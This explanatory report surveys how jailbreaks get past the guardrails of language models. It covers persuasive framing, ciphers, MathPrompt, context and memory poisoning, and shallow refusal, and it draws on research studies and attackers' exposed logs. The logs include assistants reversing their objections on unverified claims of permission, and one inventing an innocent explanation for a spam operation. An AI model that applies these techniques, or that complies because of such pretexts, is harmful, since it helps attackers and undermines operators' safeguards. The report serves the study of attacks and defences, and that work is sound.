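# Context poisoning, MathPrompt and other published ways past the guardrails of language models

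## What guardrails are and what it means to get past them

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A guardrail is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, whether the developer trains it into the model or adds it as a separate check. A jailbreak is an input, or a whole conversation, that gets the model to do what its guardrails should prevent. Published jailbreaks use very different methods. Some put a forbidden request in persuasive language, some write it in a cipher, and one, called MathPrompt, restates it as a math problem. Others delay the request and use the earlier conversation to make a harmful reply more likely, which is one meaning of "context poisoning".

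In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic, which develops Claude, judged that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible. The company instead relies on several imperfect mechanisms at once, an approach security engineers call defence in depth.

### The path of a request

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a program that breaks into a company's server through a software flaw. The user may be a criminal, or a security tester the company has hired. Anthropic classes such requests as high-risk dual use, a category in which the user's identity and authorisation distinguish honest work from an attack.

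A chatbot's software assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before it writes its next word. The user's message is only part of it. The operator's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, often come first, followed by earlier turns of the conversation and any documents, web pages or stored memories the product has fetched. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, attributes many weaknesses of language-model applications to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel. It compares this with the flaw behind SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Operators can label the parts of the context, for instance by putting tags around the user's text, but nothing in the context proves that the statements in it are true, including a user's claim to be a licensed tester.

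The request may then meet an input check. This is usually a classifier, a separate and typically smaller model that labels a prompt, a reply or both as allowed or blocked. An input classifier runs before any reply exists, so it has to estimate from the request alone what an answer would contain, and it cannot look up the tester's contract. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin, and an honest tester's request may well fall within it. A harmless request that a guardrail blocks is called a false positive. A check that covers one message at a time can also miss harmful intent. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) point out in *Guarding the Guardrails* that attackers can spread their intent over several turns that each look benign, and the intent may become explicit only late in the exchange.

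If the request passes, the main model answers or refuses. This decision comes from training rather than a written rule. Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text, then train it further on examples of good answers and on human preferences between answers. Safety training is the part of this process that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. A refusal is therefore a likely continuation of certain contexts, and other material in the context can make it less likely. The model can use the whole conversation, which a simple input filter may lack, but it ordinarily has no information from the same person's other conversations. Operators can supply some of that information. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from several conversations. OpenAI tried it on exchanges about self-harm and violence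 in which typically no single message reveals a harmful purpose. Some developers also monitor the model's internal activity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions activation classifiers, which work on the numbers inside the model rather than on its text.

An output check examines the reply and can stop it before it reaches the user. The main reason to have one is that harmful instructions may be obvious in an answer even when the user thoroughly disguised the question. However, the check can't establish what the reply will be used for. The same code can be used to test a server or to steal from it, and a reply that supplies one innocent-looking part of a larger plan may contain nothing to flag.

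In later review, operators search their logs for patterns of misuse after replies have been sent. Because nobody is waiting for an answer, they can use slower and stronger tools. Anthropic says in a report on its safeguards that it runs more powerful classifiers offline than in real time. It also expects the attackers it worries about to need dozens of queries over weeks or months, which would leave a long record in the logs. The operator can then ban an account, demand proof of identity or repair the weakness. OpenAI also applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts that it rates as higher risk. These measures can't retract a reply already sent, and the logs don't show what a user does with the text after copying it and leaving.

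How much protection several layers add to one depends on whether they tend to miss the same requests. If the input check, the model and the output check each missed one harmful request in ten, and their misses were unrelated, all three would miss only one in a thousand. But NIST notes that the failures of detection systems may correlate with those of the model they monitor, so more requests could get past all three. Many of these detectors are language models themselves, and a disguise that gets a request past the detector may also get it past the model.

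Academic work covers the layers unevenly. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, sorts published defences into five stages: filters on the prompt, safety instructions in the system prompt, further training of the model, intervention while the model is writing, and filters on the reply. The list omits later review, which NIST, OpenAI and Anthropic all count as a defence. This is probably because researchers can run a filter on a model in their own laboratory, but only a service's operator has its logs and accounts.

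### What counts as a successful jailbreak

NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack by the user that is "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". OpenAI's definition is similar but adds that the prompt is meant to elicit harmful assistance. Both definitions depend on the attacker's intent, but an experiment needs one based on the result. In the definition Xu and colleagues give, the attacker applies a transformation T to a harmful request H that the model M would normally refuse, which produces a jailbreak prompt J = T(H). The model returns a reply R = M(J). The jailbreak has succeeded if Judge(R, H) is true, meaning that the reply fulfils the intent of the original request.

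People can judge whether a reply is harmful, but large experiments generally use a judge model to do this. Xu and colleagues explain that the judge should receive the original request, H, rather than the transformed one, J, because the transformation may have changed the wording so much that the intent is no longer recognisable. A judge in an experiment therefore has an advantage over the output check in a real chatbot, which never receives the original request.

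The attack success rate is the share of attempts that a judge rules to have produced harmful help. If S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the rate over N attempts is (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N. When Xu and colleagues write out this formula, they give the judge the disguised prompt, which contradicts their earlier reasoning. This may be a mistake in the notation, but two studies that differ on whether the judge sees the disguised prompt have not measured quite the same thing.

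A low success rate per attempt can also mislead. An attack with a 1% success rate has about a 63% chance of working at least once in a hundred independent tries. One of OpenAI's tests accounts for this by giving the attacker a budget of attempts and counting the model as successful only if it resists all of them. The same test uses adaptive attacks, which are revised in response to the target's refusals or the defence's design. OpenAI separately tests static attacks, which use a fixed technique regardless of how the target responds, with a set of prompts prepared in advance. Both tests are forms of red-teaming, which means making authorised attempts to break a system in order to find its weaknesses. Both also leave out the classifiers that OpenAI uses in production. The company states that the results therefore cover only one layer of its defences, so an attack that succeeds in these tests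 may still fail against the product.

Jailbreaks also differ in breadth. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it reaches only into the safety margin, where requests are very unlikely to be harmful, and narrow if it unlocks one specific harmful behaviour. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. For the cases that concern Anthropic most, its safeguards report also requires the answers to be detailed, accurate and comprehensive. Whether a technique works on other companies' models is a separate property, which NIST calls transferability.

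The meaning of "jailbreak" is disputed. In June 2026 Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to bypass its core safeguards and give meaningful assistance, a much narrower definition than NIST's.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the senses of context poisoning

In a jailbreak the adversary is the user, while in a prompt injection it is a third party who plants instructions in material that a model reads for its user, such as a web page or an email. NIST notes that the user is often the one harmed. NIST and OpenAI also use the term "direct" prompt injection for users' attempts to override the operator's instructions, but from here on this report uses "prompt injection" only for attacks by a third party.

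Jailbreaks and injections call for different defences. Banning the account is a reasonable response to a persistent jailbreaker, but it is useless against an injection because the account belongs to the victim. Refusing harmful requests is not enough to stop injections either, because a planted instruction may ask for something ordinary, such as forwarding a document, that is harmful only because the user never wanted it.

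"Context poisoning" falls on both sides of this distinction. In one sense, a user fills the conversation with material that makes a later harmful reply more likely. The user may escalate by small steps, supply invented examples of a compliant model, or establish false premises. Echo Chamber is a well-known attack of this type. This sense is the main subject here.

Security engineers often mean something else by "context poisoning". OWASP (2025), an open-source security community, lists "Memory & Context Poisoning" among the ten main risks of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The entry concerns planted content that an agent stores and keeps relying on. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), written by a co-lead of the entry, describes an example. Cisco researchers found that malicious content from a code project could reach the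 persistent memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during routine programming work. The content could then influence the agent across sessions and projects, even after a reboot. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt, where they had carried high authority.

Data poisoning, in NIST's usage, happens earlier still. The attacker inserts or alters examples in the material a model learns from. One possible result is a backdoor, a word or phrase that later acts as a universal jailbreak for anyone who knows it. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that OWASP's 2026 list also puts poisoned data and models in a separate category from prompt injection, which it ranks first. In practice, the kinds of poisoning differ in how they are repaired. Starting a new conversation clears a context that the user has poisoned, provided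 that nothing from it was saved to memory. A poisoned memory stays until somebody finds and deletes it, and the effects of corrupted training remain in the model itself.

Giarrusso and colleagues use "data poisoning" to mean manipulation within a conversation, which is unrelated to what NIST means by the term.

### The main families

The table sorts published jailbreaks by what the user does to the request or to the conversation around it.

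| Family | What the user does | Weakness it exposes | Defence aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive framing | Gives the request a justification, a role or a fictional setting | Training to be helpful and follow instructions conflicts with training to refuse | Safety training that includes such framings; checks on the reply |
| Encoding | Writes the request in another notation | The model can interpret notations that its safety training did not cover | Safety training on more notations; rewording of the input; checks on the reply |
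| Mathematical reformulation | Restates the request as a mathematical problem | The meaning survives while the familiar signs of a harmful request disappear | Checks on the substance of the reply |
| Context poisoning | Prepares the conversation before making the request | Earlier text influences later replies, and checks on single messages miss the build-up | Checks on the whole conversation and on signals from other conversations |
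| Automated search | Has a program try and revise many prompts | Replies and refusals give the program information for its next attempt | Training against automated attackers; limits on queries; account monitoring |

The taxonomy by Giarrusso and colleagues is a useful check on this division because it also sorts attacks by mechanism rather than by the harm the attacker seeks. They drew on earlier classifications and on an exercise in which 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome attacked an Italian language model, producing 1,364 conversations. Their seven families are impersonation, persuasion, privilege escalation, goal conflict, cognitive overload, obfuscation and data poisoning. The first four are roughly subdivisions of persuasive framing. Giarrusso and colleagues treat automation as a separate dimension rather than as a family, which is reasonable because a program can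 search for prompts of any type.

They place MathPrompt under cognitive overload, among attacks that draw the model's attention away from safety constraints, rather than with the ciphers under obfuscation. The classification matters because somebody who regards MathPrompt as an encoding might try to defend against it by decoding prompts before checking them, but a mathematical restatement has no cipher to undo. NIST's scheme could group MathPrompt with the ciphers. Its category of mismatched generalisation covers any input that the model can understand but that lies outside its safety training, which arguably describes both.

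Other attacks are classified even less consistently. NIST puts splitting a request into fragments in the same category as ciphers and translation, while Giarrusso and colleagues group it with mathematics. Crescendo, which approaches its goal over several harmless-looking turns, appears under automated red-teaming in NIST's report and under multi-round attacks in the survey by Xu and colleagues. From its description, it would also fit "incremental poisoning" in the Sapienza taxonomy. Xu and colleagues assign each attack to its dominant mechanism. The Sapienza team allowed several labels per conversation, and most of their conversations needed more than one.

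## Why safety training fails, and why persuasion works

Several of these classifications go back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two causes for models still answering harmful requests after extensive safety training: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that refusal depended heavily on the first few words of a reply. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, but the ideas remain in use. For example, *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) sorts attacks by the two causes from *Jailbroken*.

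### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Some prompts bring these aims into conflict, which Wei and colleagues call competing objectives. For example, suppose a homework tutor is trained to answer questions fully but withhold solutions to assigned exercises. A pupil asks for a complete worked solution to an exercise that differs from an assigned one by a single number. The tutor can't fully satisfy both aims, and its answer will depend on how strongly training reinforced each and how the pupil phrased the question.

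Mismatched generalisation, also a NIST category, occurs when a model's abilities extend beyond its safety training. Suppose the developers used only English exercises to teach the tutor to withhold solutions. The model can also read Welsh, which it learned from its original training text, so a pupil who asks in Welsh may get the solution. The two aims needn't conflict here, since the tutor may never have learned that the rule applies in Welsh. Such gaps are likely because general training covers far more material than safety training. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) adds that safety training on limited data tends to overfit, so the model learns the patterns of its training examples rather than the general rule.

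Wei and colleagues tested the two ideas by using them to design new attacks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They started with 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming, then tried the most successful attacks on 317 more requests. For some attacks, they also made a control version that kept the format but changed the feature they thought made the attack work. The control versions worked much less often on GPT-4, so the unusual format alone can't explain why the attacks succeeded. For each of the 32 requests, at least one attack succeeded against each model.

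The researchers labelled the replies by hand, but they counted any on-topic answer as a success without grading its accuracy. Those answers may fall short of the detailed and accurate help that worries Anthropic most. The researchers also had no access to the companies' training data, and they acknowledge that they confirmed the two causes only indirectly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two causes a prominent hypothesis and said the reasons for failure were not sufficiently understood.

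Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve either problem. They pointed to the training objective of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model on whose method they say GPT-4 was based. In simplified form, training maximises

R − βD + γL

where R is the score for answers that people prefer, D measures how far the model has moved from its earlier version, and L measures how well it still predicts ordinary text. The weights β and γ set the balance. The last two terms protect the model's general abilities, but they also penalise some of the changes that safety training might otherwise make. A larger model trained on the same objective faces the same trade-off.

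Greater ability can make mismatched generalisation worse. GPT-4 answered some disguised requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo had been safe from only because it couldn't understand them. A simple classifier can't flag a request it can't understand, and Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

### Refusal in the first few words

Qi and colleagues found that, on a set of 330 harmful instructions, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat started 96.1% of its replies with one of two stock refusal phrases, and a version of Google's Gemma started 96.7% with a single phrase. They then tested the base models, which had not yet had safety training, by supplying a refusal phrase as the start of each reply. The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma.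 The base models had evidently learned from ordinary text that a reply which begins by declining usually goes on declining, so safety training could get most of its effect by changing only the opening.

To find out whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues compared the base and safety-trained models one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and at each position a model gives every possible next token a probability. The difference between two models' probabilities can be expressed as a Kullback–Leibler divergence:

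D_k = Σ P_k(w) log [P_k(w) / Q_k(w)]

Here P_k(w) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token w at position k, Q_k(w) is the base model's probability, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Both models receive the same request and the same reply up to that point. If their predictions are identical, the divergence is zero. The researchers gave both models harmful answers prepared in advance and calculated the divergence at each position. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so well into a harmful answer, the safety-trained model predicted nearly the same continuation as a model with no safety training.

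The paper calls this shallow safety alignment and illustrates it with an extreme case. Let x be a harmful request and h a harmful answer whose first token is h₁. The probability of the whole answer is

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

Training can reduce the chance of a harmful answer to zero by preventing the model from starting one, even if the model would always continue one already started. Such a model looks safe in ordinary tests, but it has no protection if anything gets it past the first token. The real models were less extreme, but when the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to more than half as that beginning grew longer.

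Training can stop at the opening because people who write example replies have little reason to begin a harmful answer and then break off. If a model instead learns from scores on its own replies and always opens with a refusal, it almost never starts a harmful answer, so training rarely penalises what would have followed. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) likewise attributes shallow refusal to a training signal that is strong for early tokens and fades for later ones.

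Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, tried to derive this fading mathematically. Once a refusal has started, even the base model can continue it, so training on the later words changes the model little. If the base model already gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, their theorem limits the gradient of its predictions at that position to less than C√(2ε), where C is a constant. Training uses the gradient to adjust the model, so a small ε means little change. In two Llama models the probability did rise sharply after the first tokens, but the measured values were nearer 0.5 than 1. With ε at 0.5 the limit is C, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any fading. Lyu and colleagues argue that 0.5 is already high for ordinary language, where many wordings would fit, and describe the measurements as a soft version of their assumption.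 Their explanation is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it for the models they measured.

Qi and colleagues tested a remedy by training Llama-2-7B-Chat to stop partway through harmful answers. They wrote 256 examples in which a refusal follows the first part of a harmful answer, and mixed them with ordinary instructions to keep the model useful. Before this training, supplying the start of a harmful answer produced harmful replies in 42% to 57% of cases, depending on the length of the start. Afterwards, it did so in 3% to 5%. The training helped less against prompts found by automated search, whose success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on one set of requests and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another. The model became only slightly less useful. In a standard comparison, its answers were judged better than those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. However, it remained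 vulnerable to anyone able to train it further on harmful examples.

Later work has revised the idea that training only needs to extend refusal deeper into the reply. Lyu and colleagues argue that a reply can turn harmful even after a long, safe beginning, so training should teach the model to recover at any point. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallow but accepts that safety will be decided early in the reply. Its method has the model write an assessment of the request and a decision before it answers. The divergence from the model without this method then spreads over the assessment and peaks near the decision, instead of being concentrated in a stock phrase.

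Other researchers have looked for the parts of a model that produce refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites work that traces over 90% of the causal effect on safety behaviour to as few as 5% of a model's neurons. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions that such evidence comes from selected models and settings. It accepts that some refusal behaviour is modular, but rejects the conclusion that safety as a whole is just a filter added at the end.

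Evidence also suggests that recognising harm and refusing are partly separate processes. *HARC* (2026) represents each as a direction, meaning a pattern in the numbers inside the model, and finds that the two directions diverge in certain layers in five model families. The paper's hypothesis is that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal whether or not the harm signal is present. If so, a model may comply despite an internal signal that the request is harmful, and a detector that reads the model's internal state could catch that signal even when the reply doesn't show it.

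### Role-play, authority and good purposes

Persuasive framing usually states the harmful request plainly and adds a reason to grant it, which makes it a fairly clear case of competing objectives. In role-play, the instruction to stay in character and the model's tendency to continue a story consistently both work against refusal. Claiming authority or a good purpose, such as research, makes the request resemble many that a helpful model should answer. Giarrusso and colleagues also count emotional appeals, urgency and threats as persuasion, though threats add pressure rather than a justification.

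Training a model against one kind of attack can block that attack but also cause false positives. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, and there is evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. But it also refused a harmless role-play request, and other kinds of attack still worked.

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) is the largest controlled test of persuasion covered here. It tested seven principles from the psychology of influence, including authority, prior commitment and shared identity, by comparing prompts that used each principle with prompts of similar length and tone that did not. The main experiment used requests about regulated substances in 126,000 conversations with three reasoning models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Compliance rose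 from 35.3% without persuasion to 51.3% with it. It increased for every principle on every model, although 2 of the 21 increases were not statistically significant.

Meincke and colleagues deliberately chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, since a persuasive prompt can't show much effect where the answer is always the same. The baseline of 35.3% therefore doesn't mean that these models usually answer a third of harmful requests. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the rates also include partial help that left out essential details. The experiment used only English, and small changes in wording could alter the effect, so the researchers warn against ranking the principles by their results.

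Their proposed explanation adds to the one based on competing objectives. In the text from which models learn, people often defer to experts, keep to earlier commitments and treat members of their own group more leniently. Human feedback then rewards polite and cooperative answers. A model could learn these patterns without having feelings for a user to exploit. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that models complied more readily when told that a survey of people supported a request, while a survey of AIs had no effect. This informal observation fits the explanation well, and a general tendency to be helpful would not obviously produce the difference. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) found a related pattern among models used as attackers, whose success tracked their social science scores more closely than their science and mathematics scores, but this is only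 a correlation.

### What attackers' own logs contain

*Keep going bro, you've got this*, an analysis released in August 2026 by Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, offers some direct evidence of what criminals actually type, which laboratory experiments can't provide. The researchers collected prompt logs that attackers had left exposed, including logs from the programming tools Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. They found no sophisticated encoding. Most of the time the attackers simply said they had permission, and often this was enough. They commonly claimed to own the equipment or to be taking part in a security competition or a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting flaws. Some also split their work into harmless-looking parts, or stored claims of authorisation in a tool's memory.

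In one case a user was building a system to send bulk email. The assistant at first objected that the recipients had never signed up and that the subject lines implied a relationship that might not exist. The user then claimed that the addresses belonged to the service's own former members. The assistant reversed its assessment and supplied an innocent explanation that the user had not offered for the suspicious names of the address lists. Talos found public records that undercut the user's claim.

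The guardrails sometimes held. In some logs the model asked for written authorisation or refused to run an attack on a live website. But refusals could come late. One model objected to a tool for flooding servers with traffic only after it had built the basic version. Another attacker switched to a model without guardrails after being refused.

Cisco Talos describes its sample only as "a significant corpus" and gives neither a total nor a success rate. One case has 5 sessions, another has 64 and a third has two very long ones, while for a fourth the researchers recovered no conversation. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers had exposed the material by mistake. More careful attackers, who may well use more technical methods, are therefore probably under-represented. Some of the users may not have been attackers. The person behind the 64 sessions,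 for instance, had a report attributed to a security company, although other parts of the logs looked less legitimate.

No one repeated the requests without the claims of permission, so some might have succeeded anyway. The logs are good evidence that plain claims are common among the attackers Talos could observe, but weaker evidence of how much difference the claims made.

### Where the explanations fall short

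The theory of competing objectives predicts that persuasion can work in ordinary language and on subjects that safety training has covered, and that a model trained to resist one justification may accept another. Both predictions fit the evidence, but the theory doesn't specify in advance whether helpfulness or safety will be stronger, so it can explain either a jailbreak or a refusal after the fact. A quantitative version would need some way to measure the strength of each objective before seeing the model's answer.

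In the bulk-email case, the user's claim would have answered the assistant's main objection if it had been true. Much of the failure lay in accepting that claim without evidence, and rebalancing helpfulness and safety would not supply the evidence. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that models are "in a tough spot" because they also have to support professional security researchers. A later item in Cisco Talos' *On the Radar* makes the opposite complaint to the August analysis, that increasingly restrictive models impose a "safety penalty" on defenders responding to attacks.

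Mismatched generalisation seems a poor explanation for why plain-language claims of permission work, since developers of programming tools have every reason to anticipate them. It is more useful for explaining why unfamiliar forms of request work, but only when the model can understand the request. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) tested persuasion in English and several Indian languages and found models more susceptible in the languages they handled fluently, the reverse of what one might expect from gaps in safety training alone. Lower success rates in the other languages often reflected weak comprehension rather than better safety.

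Shallow refusal explains why a reply that has begun to comply tends to continue. It is much less useful for explaining why a false claim of authority would change the reply's first words. The late objections in the Talos logs are consistent with shallow refusal, because each turn of a conversation starts a new reply with its own first words.

All of this makes it hard to predict whether a newer model will be easier or harder to persuade. Meincke and colleagues found a much larger effect in their preliminary study of GPT-4o mini, where persuasion raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* presents the smaller effect in the later models as good news. However, the preliminary study used easier requests, such as asking the model to insult the user, and a smaller model that did not reason before answering, so the comparison can't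 show how much of the difference comes from progress in safety. Meincke and Shapiro did notice that newer models sometimes identified a persuasion tactic, and compliance then fell sharply. Greater ability can evidently help a model see through a pretext as well as understand it.

Across 13 kinds of attack, Xu and colleagues found much lower average success rates on some recent models that reason about safety before replying. But the average was higher on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, at 61.8%, than on its earlier Qwen2.5-Max, at 35.1%. None of the three theories would have predicted that from the release dates, because ability, the coverage of safety training and the developer's tolerance for false positives can all change between two models. Alibaba has not disclosed how it trained Qwen3-235B for safety.

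## Requests hidden by encoding or restated as mathematics

Encoding a harmful request or restating it as mathematics can get past guardrails when the model still understands the request but the guardrails don't recognise it as harmful. This can happen because safety training didn't cover that form of request, which is called mismatched generalisation, or because the filter in front of the model misses it. Developers have little reason to limit the forms a model understands, because people with honest purposes also send code, formulas and text in rare scripts. Mostly they have to extend the guardrails to cover more forms, and how hard that is depends on what the disguise changes.

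### Changed spelling and restated meaning

Ciphers and other encodings change how a request is spelled, but the original wording can still be recovered, just as anyone who knows Braille can turn a Braille train timetable back into print letter by letter.

Restating a request as mathematics can change more than its spelling. For example, a question about whether two trains will meet can become one about whether two lines cross on a graph. No decoding key can recover the trains from the graph, because the same lines could describe two prices or two tanks filling with water. A reader has to infer the subject from whatever clues are left. There must be some, because a model that couldn't tell what a problem was about couldn't give harmful help with it. In principle, then, a filter that interprets text as well as the model could find those clues too.

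People who build filters make a similar distinction. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which presents a small filter model, uses "surface obfuscation" to mean changes to the text that preserve its intended meaning, and treats reframed requests as a separate problem. *DoubtProbe* (2026) distinguishes attacks with a visibly odd structure from those that read as coherent text but change how the model interprets it. The distinction isn't sharp. Giarrusso and colleagues group paraphrases with misspellings, although a paraphrase replaces the words themselves.

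A harmful request can also be restated as an ordinary engineering task. *Behind the Mask* (Zheng, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2025) collects 400 prompts of this kind. They contain no unusual notation, and a filter that searches for forbidden keywords would find few of them.

A filter can undo known encodings quickly. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes one that looks for a familiar encoding, turns it back into plain text by a fixed rule and then classifies the result. Preparing the prompt adds less than 0.1 milliseconds. Legitimate prompts can contain the same encoding patterns, so the filter still has to judge the decoded text.

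A rule of this kind works only on notations its designers foresaw, and tests don't always show how it handles others. Five of the eight disguises in the *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* evaluation also appeared in the filter's training data. The other three were two changes of capitalisation and an informal rewording, which are mild compared with an unfamiliar cipher.

### What MathPrompt measured

*Jailbreaking Large Language Models with Symbolic Mathematics* (Bethany, Nolazco Flores and colleagues, September 2024) introduced MathPrompt, the best-known mathematical attack. The researchers restated 120 questions about harmful behaviour as mathematical problems. On average, the target models gave harmful answers to 73.6% of the mathematical versions, compared with about 1% of the original questions. Developers have since replaced those models, so the result is now mainly of historical interest, but later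 papers still cite it.

A judge model classified the replies as harmful or harmless. When people checked 100 randomly chosen replies, they agreed with it on 87. The paper doesn't report how many of the other 13 were harmless replies that the judge had labelled harmful. Even if all 13 were, the true rate would be around 60%, so errors by the judge can't explain the difference from 1%.

Bethany and colleagues describe their targets as 13 models, but there were eleven. Two Google models appear twice, once with their default safety settings and once with the adjustable filters turned off. Counting each of them once, at the default settings, gives an average success rate of 73.5%, so the double counting barely changes the average. Turning the filters off raised the success rate by 0.8 percentage points on one model and 7.5 on the other, or one and nine more questions out of 120. The paper calls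 this a slight increase, which is fair for the first model but generous for the second. Even with the filters on, most of the mathematical versions got through on both models.

To explain the result, the researchers measured how similar the original questions were to their mathematical versions. A text-comparison model turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and the similarity of two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

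cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means the texts have little in common, as measured by the comparison model. The average was 0.27. Bethany and colleagues conclude that restating a request as mathematics fundamentally changes how the target represents it, which lets the request past the safety filters.

The measurement doesn't support that conclusion. The vectors came from a small, separate text-comparison model, so they don't show how the target models or their filters represented the prompts. The targets must have recovered much of the original subject, because the judge matched their answers to the original questions. Almost any ordinary sentence would also be expected to score low when compared with a block of symbols. Running the same comparison on harmless questions would show how much of the drop comes from the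 notation alone.

The study also didn't measure whether the answers were useful. Its judge required a reply to be unambiguous, more than minimal and related to the original question, but a reply can meet all three criteria and still be wrong.

There is better evidence on accuracy for ciphers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, gave Anthropic's models multiple-choice science questions under 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers. They measured the jailbreak tax, which is the loss of accuracy in a model's answers when somebody has jailbroken it. As a share of the model's normal accuracy, it is

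tax = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀

where A₀ is the accuracy without a jailbreak and A₁ the accuracy with one. The average tax was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, a small model, but only 7.7% for Opus 4.6 when it had the most time to think. Smaller models often failed to decode the question at all. In the transcripts that the researchers examined, success at decoding correlated strongly with accuracy, with a coefficient of 0.79. The tax was also higher on questions that needed a lot of reasoning than on those that mainly tested recall.

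A cipher may confuse a weak model and so protect it, but a developer can't count on this with a strong model. It is less clear whether the same holds for mathematics, because a restatement can drop details that the model then has to guess, whereas a cipher preserves every letter of the request. The nine jailbreaks without ciphers relied on techniques such as role-play and prompt injection, so the averages don't apply directly to MathPrompt.

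### Whether the symbols matter

MathPrompt seems to work because it restates a request as a mathematical problem, not because it uses symbols, so filtering for symbols would probably not be enough. In *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (May 2026), Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita found that harmful requests fully restated as mathematical problems succeeded about 46% of the time, compared with 11% for requests with mathematical symbols merely added and 10% for plain requests. GPT-5 resisted the restated requests better than older models did.

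Those averages don't all cover the same models. Eight models received the plain and restated requests, but only four of them received the requests with added symbols. On those four, the rates were about 56% for restated requests, 11% for added symbols and 8% for plain requests, so the gap is wider when the same models are compared.

The restated requests also differed from the others in length, complexity and layout, so Zhang and colleagues accept that they can't attribute the whole gap to the restatement. In another experiment, they doubled the length of some prompts by repeating them, and the success rate changed by less than half a percentage point on average. Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but complexity and layout still might.

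The absolute rates are less reliable than the comparison. A single judge model labelled every reply as a jailbreak or a refusal, and no person checked its decisions. The labels don't record whether a harmful reply was complete enough to act on. Each model answered each prompt only once. The paper states that there was no random variation to report because the models ran deterministically, but the GPT-5 models ran at default settings that the researchers couldn't change.

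Some of the differences between models fit the account based on U and R. An older open model with no explicit safety training gave harmful answers to restated requests less often than several safety-trained models did. Zhang and colleagues think it probably couldn't follow the mathematics well enough. GPT-5 certainly could follow mathematics, so its lower rate probably has a different cause. A filter that blocks some biology-related requests before they reach the model may explain part of it. GPT-5's rate on restated requests was still well above its rate on plain ones, and another recent model in the test did no better than the older models.

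Defenders need filters that detect what a request means rather than the notation it uses. Zhang and colleagues suggest flagging prompts with unusually many mathematical symbols as one possible measure. This would catch some restated requests, but it would also block a lot of homework and research, and it would miss the same requests written in ordinary sentences.

### Filters that try to recover the meaning

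Training a filter on harmful and harmless examples that look alike can stop it from relying on notation. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a report by Ant Group's AI security laboratory on its filter models, takes this approach. Its list of risks pairs risky and harmless examples in the same notation, including mathematics, so a filter can't use the notation to tell them apart. However, the filters cover security threats to AI agents, such as malicious code and stolen data, and leave out subjects such as violence and drugs, so their scores are little evidence of how they would handle the kinds of question in MathPrompt.

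Commercial systems also seem to catch harmful wording better than harmful intent. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, ran 3,312 single-message tests on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They designed each technique to get past a particular kind of check and gave partial credit for replies that leaked some harmful information. Techniques aimed at checks on a prompt's literal wording scored 13%, compared with 53% for all techniques. Because the researchers couldn't see the companies' actual checks, a low score may mean that a check is strong or that the techniques chosen to test it were weak.

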